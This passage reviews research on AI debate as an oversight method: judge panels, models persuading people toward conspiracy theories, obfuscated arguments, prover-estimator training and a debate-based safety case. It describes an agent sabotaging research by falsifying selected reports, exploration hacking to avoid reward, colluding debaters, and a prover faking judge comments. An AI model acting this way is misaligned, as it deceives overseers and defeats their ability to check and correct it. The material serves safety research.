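People corrected themselves more than most of the models did, but they weren't more accurate. GPT-5.2 ended at 90%, far above the human judges. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so debate could correct few errors but risked overturning many right answers. Planted beliefs are also imperfect substitutes for real ones. The model was told to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind for strong reasons, so a model that kept its answer may only have been following the first instruction.

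The clearest failure was with Gemma-3-4B as the judge. It answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly on its own, but did no better than guessing after a debate between two copies of a much stronger model. With a judge that weak, the honest side had no advantage even on average.

### More judges

One remedy is to use several judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any method tried with people. Letting people discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy.

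Taking a majority vote among judges reduces random errors but makes shared ones worse. If three judges err independently and each is right 58% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time. But if a question misleads people, so that each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35% of the time with three judges and 29% with seven. Training a debater against a panel would favor arguments that exploit these shared errors.

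In the AI panels, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three. When the copies discussed a case in groups of three, a judge in the minority gave in 26% of the time if its planted belief was correct, but only 18% of the time if it was false. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, to 19% and 26%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

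These panels judged arguments from models that had been prompted to debate but not trained to find arguments that would fool the whole panel. A jury used in training would have to resist such arguments.

### One persuader and a later correction

The truth may have no advantage when a model argues without an opponent. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false.

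The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. People's belief in a theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between these shifts could easily be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o produced similar shifts. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 changed people's beliefs more when promoting a theory than when debunking one, and Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories.

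Some participants in the first study had heard the model argue for a theory. After those conversations, the researchers told them that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This supports the hope behind debate, since a specific refutation reversed the effect of a lie that had persuaded people when it was unopposed. But the correction had advantages that no debater gets, because the researchers vouched for it, it came last, and the first model couldn't reply.

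When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote a theory using only accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the accuracy requirement. The model could mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. In debates with verified quotations, the software that checks the quotations can't detect such omissions, but an opponent who has read the same text can.

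### A flaw that nobody could find

If a debater can't find the flaw in an opponent's argument, they can't show it to the judge, however good the judge is. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported this problem in debates between people at OpenAI. The judges had no expertise in the subject, and many of the questions were about physics, where a wrong answer can seem obviously right to a layperson.

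The first debates were free-form, and debaters defending a false answer dodged questions, used ambiguous terms, and changed what they meant when challenged. The researchers therefore required debaters to break their arguments into explicit claims, let the opponent choose which claim to dispute, and added cross-examination to establish what a debater had meant earlier.

The new rules made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters could still build obfuscated arguments. These arose in ordinary reasoning about physics. The honest debater might know from a different line of reasoning that the conclusion was false, but still be unable to identify the faulty step.

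If an honest debater is allowed to say, "This argument has a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it," a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, and the judge would have no way to tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano identified this problem but had no solution at the time. Prover-estimator debate is a later attempt at one.

The evidence consists of cases that came up during development of the rules, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. A stronger model may find an error in a fixed argument that human debaters would miss. But the dishonest side is also a stronger model, and it can write a longer argument or hide the error better.

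### Could later experiments have found it?

Few later studies report obfuscated arguments. This could be because the problem is rare or because, as Irving wrote in an online comment, the follow-up experiments were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem."

Debates about a short story are a poor place to look for obfuscated arguments, which need many steps or steps that take a lot of work to check. A false claim about the plot usually conflicts with some passage, and a debater can find that passage by rereading a few thousand words. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, an opening speech had at most 750 characters, or roughly 125 words. That is enough for perhaps half a dozen steps, so an opponent who challenged one at random would have a fair chance of picking the false one.

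The analysis of errors might not reveal obfuscated arguments either. Judges got about 25 of Michael and colleagues' 154 human debates wrong. If 3% of the debates had contained an obfuscated argument, those five or so cases would be mixed in with errors caused by missed evidence, faulty questions and judges who stopped too early.

Mathematics problems with a known final answer come closer, because a solution can be long and its mistake subtle. But the judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 runs had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so a critic that couldn't find the mistake could solve the problem another way and present a different answer. If that failed, the debate would be counted as a wrong answer accepted, without any record of why. The proposer also had easier ways to win, such as faking comments from the judge, which takes much less skill than hiding an error in a long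 derivation.

A direct test for obfuscated arguments would use long derivations, each with one planted error, and honest debaters who know that the conclusion is false. Researchers could measure how often the debaters find the error as the derivations get longer. They would also need sound derivations of the same length, to check that the debate rules don't reject those too. Irving writes that he and his colleagues hope to build datasets for studying obfuscated arguments and to see more debate experiments with people. Until someone runs such tests, the rarity of obfuscated arguments in published experiments is weak evidence that they are rare in general.

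### A prover that barely moved

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate. The prover began by claiming that a particular answer to a question from QuALITY was correct. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the last claim by checking it several times and taking a majority vote.

Both players started as a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small. The researchers trained them for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, so the prover had at most about 20 updates.

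Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60%, and its Brier score (the average squared gap between its probabilities and the truth) kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model remained almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In one published transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%.

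Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that the play was uninformative mainly because the models hadn't learned the game. They describe the players as exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or collapsing into equilibria that carry no information, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support. The prover had hardly changed, so it hadn't converged on a strategy, and they didn't test whether the players were at an equilibrium.

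The game also differed from the one in the theorem.

| | Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol | Guan and Hou's version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's training signal | The payoffs of the game | A stronger model's true-or-false labels for the subclaims |
| Prover's reward | An opening reward for its answer, then gains for correctly calling the estimator's figures too high or too low | Rewards for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers |
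| Who settles the last claim | A person who may be weaker than both players | Models much stronger than both players |
| Arguments | The honest prover must have stable ones | No check that subclaims support the claim |

The experiment follows the theorists' advice in one respect, by updating the estimator more often than the prover. But it also labels the subclaims, which removes much of the reason for the protocol, since the protocol is meant for claims that nobody can label. Even with the labels, the estimator in this version didn't learn.

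Guan and Hou say that their result doesn't refute prover-estimator debate. They also call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, which is hard to reconcile with the limitations they list: small models, shallow debates, little computing power and noisy labels. If the protocol works well for capable models, a one-billion-parameter model would still fail perhaps 95% of the time. If the protocol doesn't work for any model, the small model would fail every time. Someone who began with even odds that the protocol works for capable models should therefore lower that probability only to about 49% after seeing the small model fail.

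The study is more useful as a guide to what has to work first. The theorem assumes that an honest prover knows a good way to divide its claim, but these provers couldn't coherently divide a question about a story. Guan and Hou recommend making the final labels reliable, then checking that subclaims follow from their parent claims, then training the estimator alone, and only then training both players together. Kenton and colleagues' much larger runs did level off without obvious cycles, but they used a different game, with a critic in place of an estimator.

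### What a safety case would have to show

Even if every assumption held, a theorem about debate would be only one part of an argument that an AI system is safe. Marie Buhl, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues outline the rest in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims.

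1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

A rising win rate isn't enough to support the first claim, because a model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for exploration guarantees, meaning some assurance that the model has tried the strategies that would have earned more reward. The theorems don't provide this assurance, because they assume that the players already choose their best strategies.

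The theorems provide most of the support for the second claim, but they depend on a solution to obfuscated arguments and on good human input. The studies of human judges are relevant to the human input. If people share a bias on some class of questions, an agent can play the debate game perfectly and still be wrong on that whole class.

The third claim depends on continuing to train the agent while the company uses it, so that training can correct new dishonest behaviour. This works only if the agent can't do irreparable damage before it is corrected, which leads to the fourth claim. Suppose an agent is honest in 95% of its reports, about the level that the prover-estimator theorem guarantees when ε is 1%. Up to 50 in 1,000 reports may then be false. The company may be safe if sabotage requires hundreds of false reports, but 95% is far too low if it requires only one, about a crucial safety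 test. A dishonest agent could choose which reports to falsify, and the company can't tell from the average which ones are false.

The sketch thus limits what debate has to achieve, but it offers no assurance for decisions where a single mistake would be catastrophic.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on much stronger systems

In a 90-minute public exchange in August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, discussed, among other subjects, whether such an argument could extend to systems far more capable than people. According to the transcript by gustaf (2026), they began by stating beliefs that they thought the other would reject. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman systems was "beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them, and Irving raised his hand to signal strong disagreement.

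*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky, raises three objections that apply to debate. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns from their verdicts learns to produce those errors. Setting AI systems against one another stops working once they can coordinate. And a method tested only on weaker systems has to work the first time on a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

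Irving's side of the argument appears in the safety-case sketch he co-wrote, which treats human error, obfuscation and exploration as separate research problems, each with conditions that someone could try to prove or test. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded that June for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, and he doesn't claim that present methods will carry over unchanged. If he is right, success with models that people can still check would be limited evidence about later ones, which is one reason to want theorems as well as experiments.

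The theorems assume that debaters care only about reward, so that in a zero-sum game they have nothing to gain by cooperating. Debaters that shared some further goal, such as getting a false answer past the judge, could give up reward to pursue it. Training would normally penalise a debater for giving up a win, but only if the other debater sometimes took that win and so showed that it was available. Two copies of one model might never do so, which is why the safety case needs its exploration guarantees.
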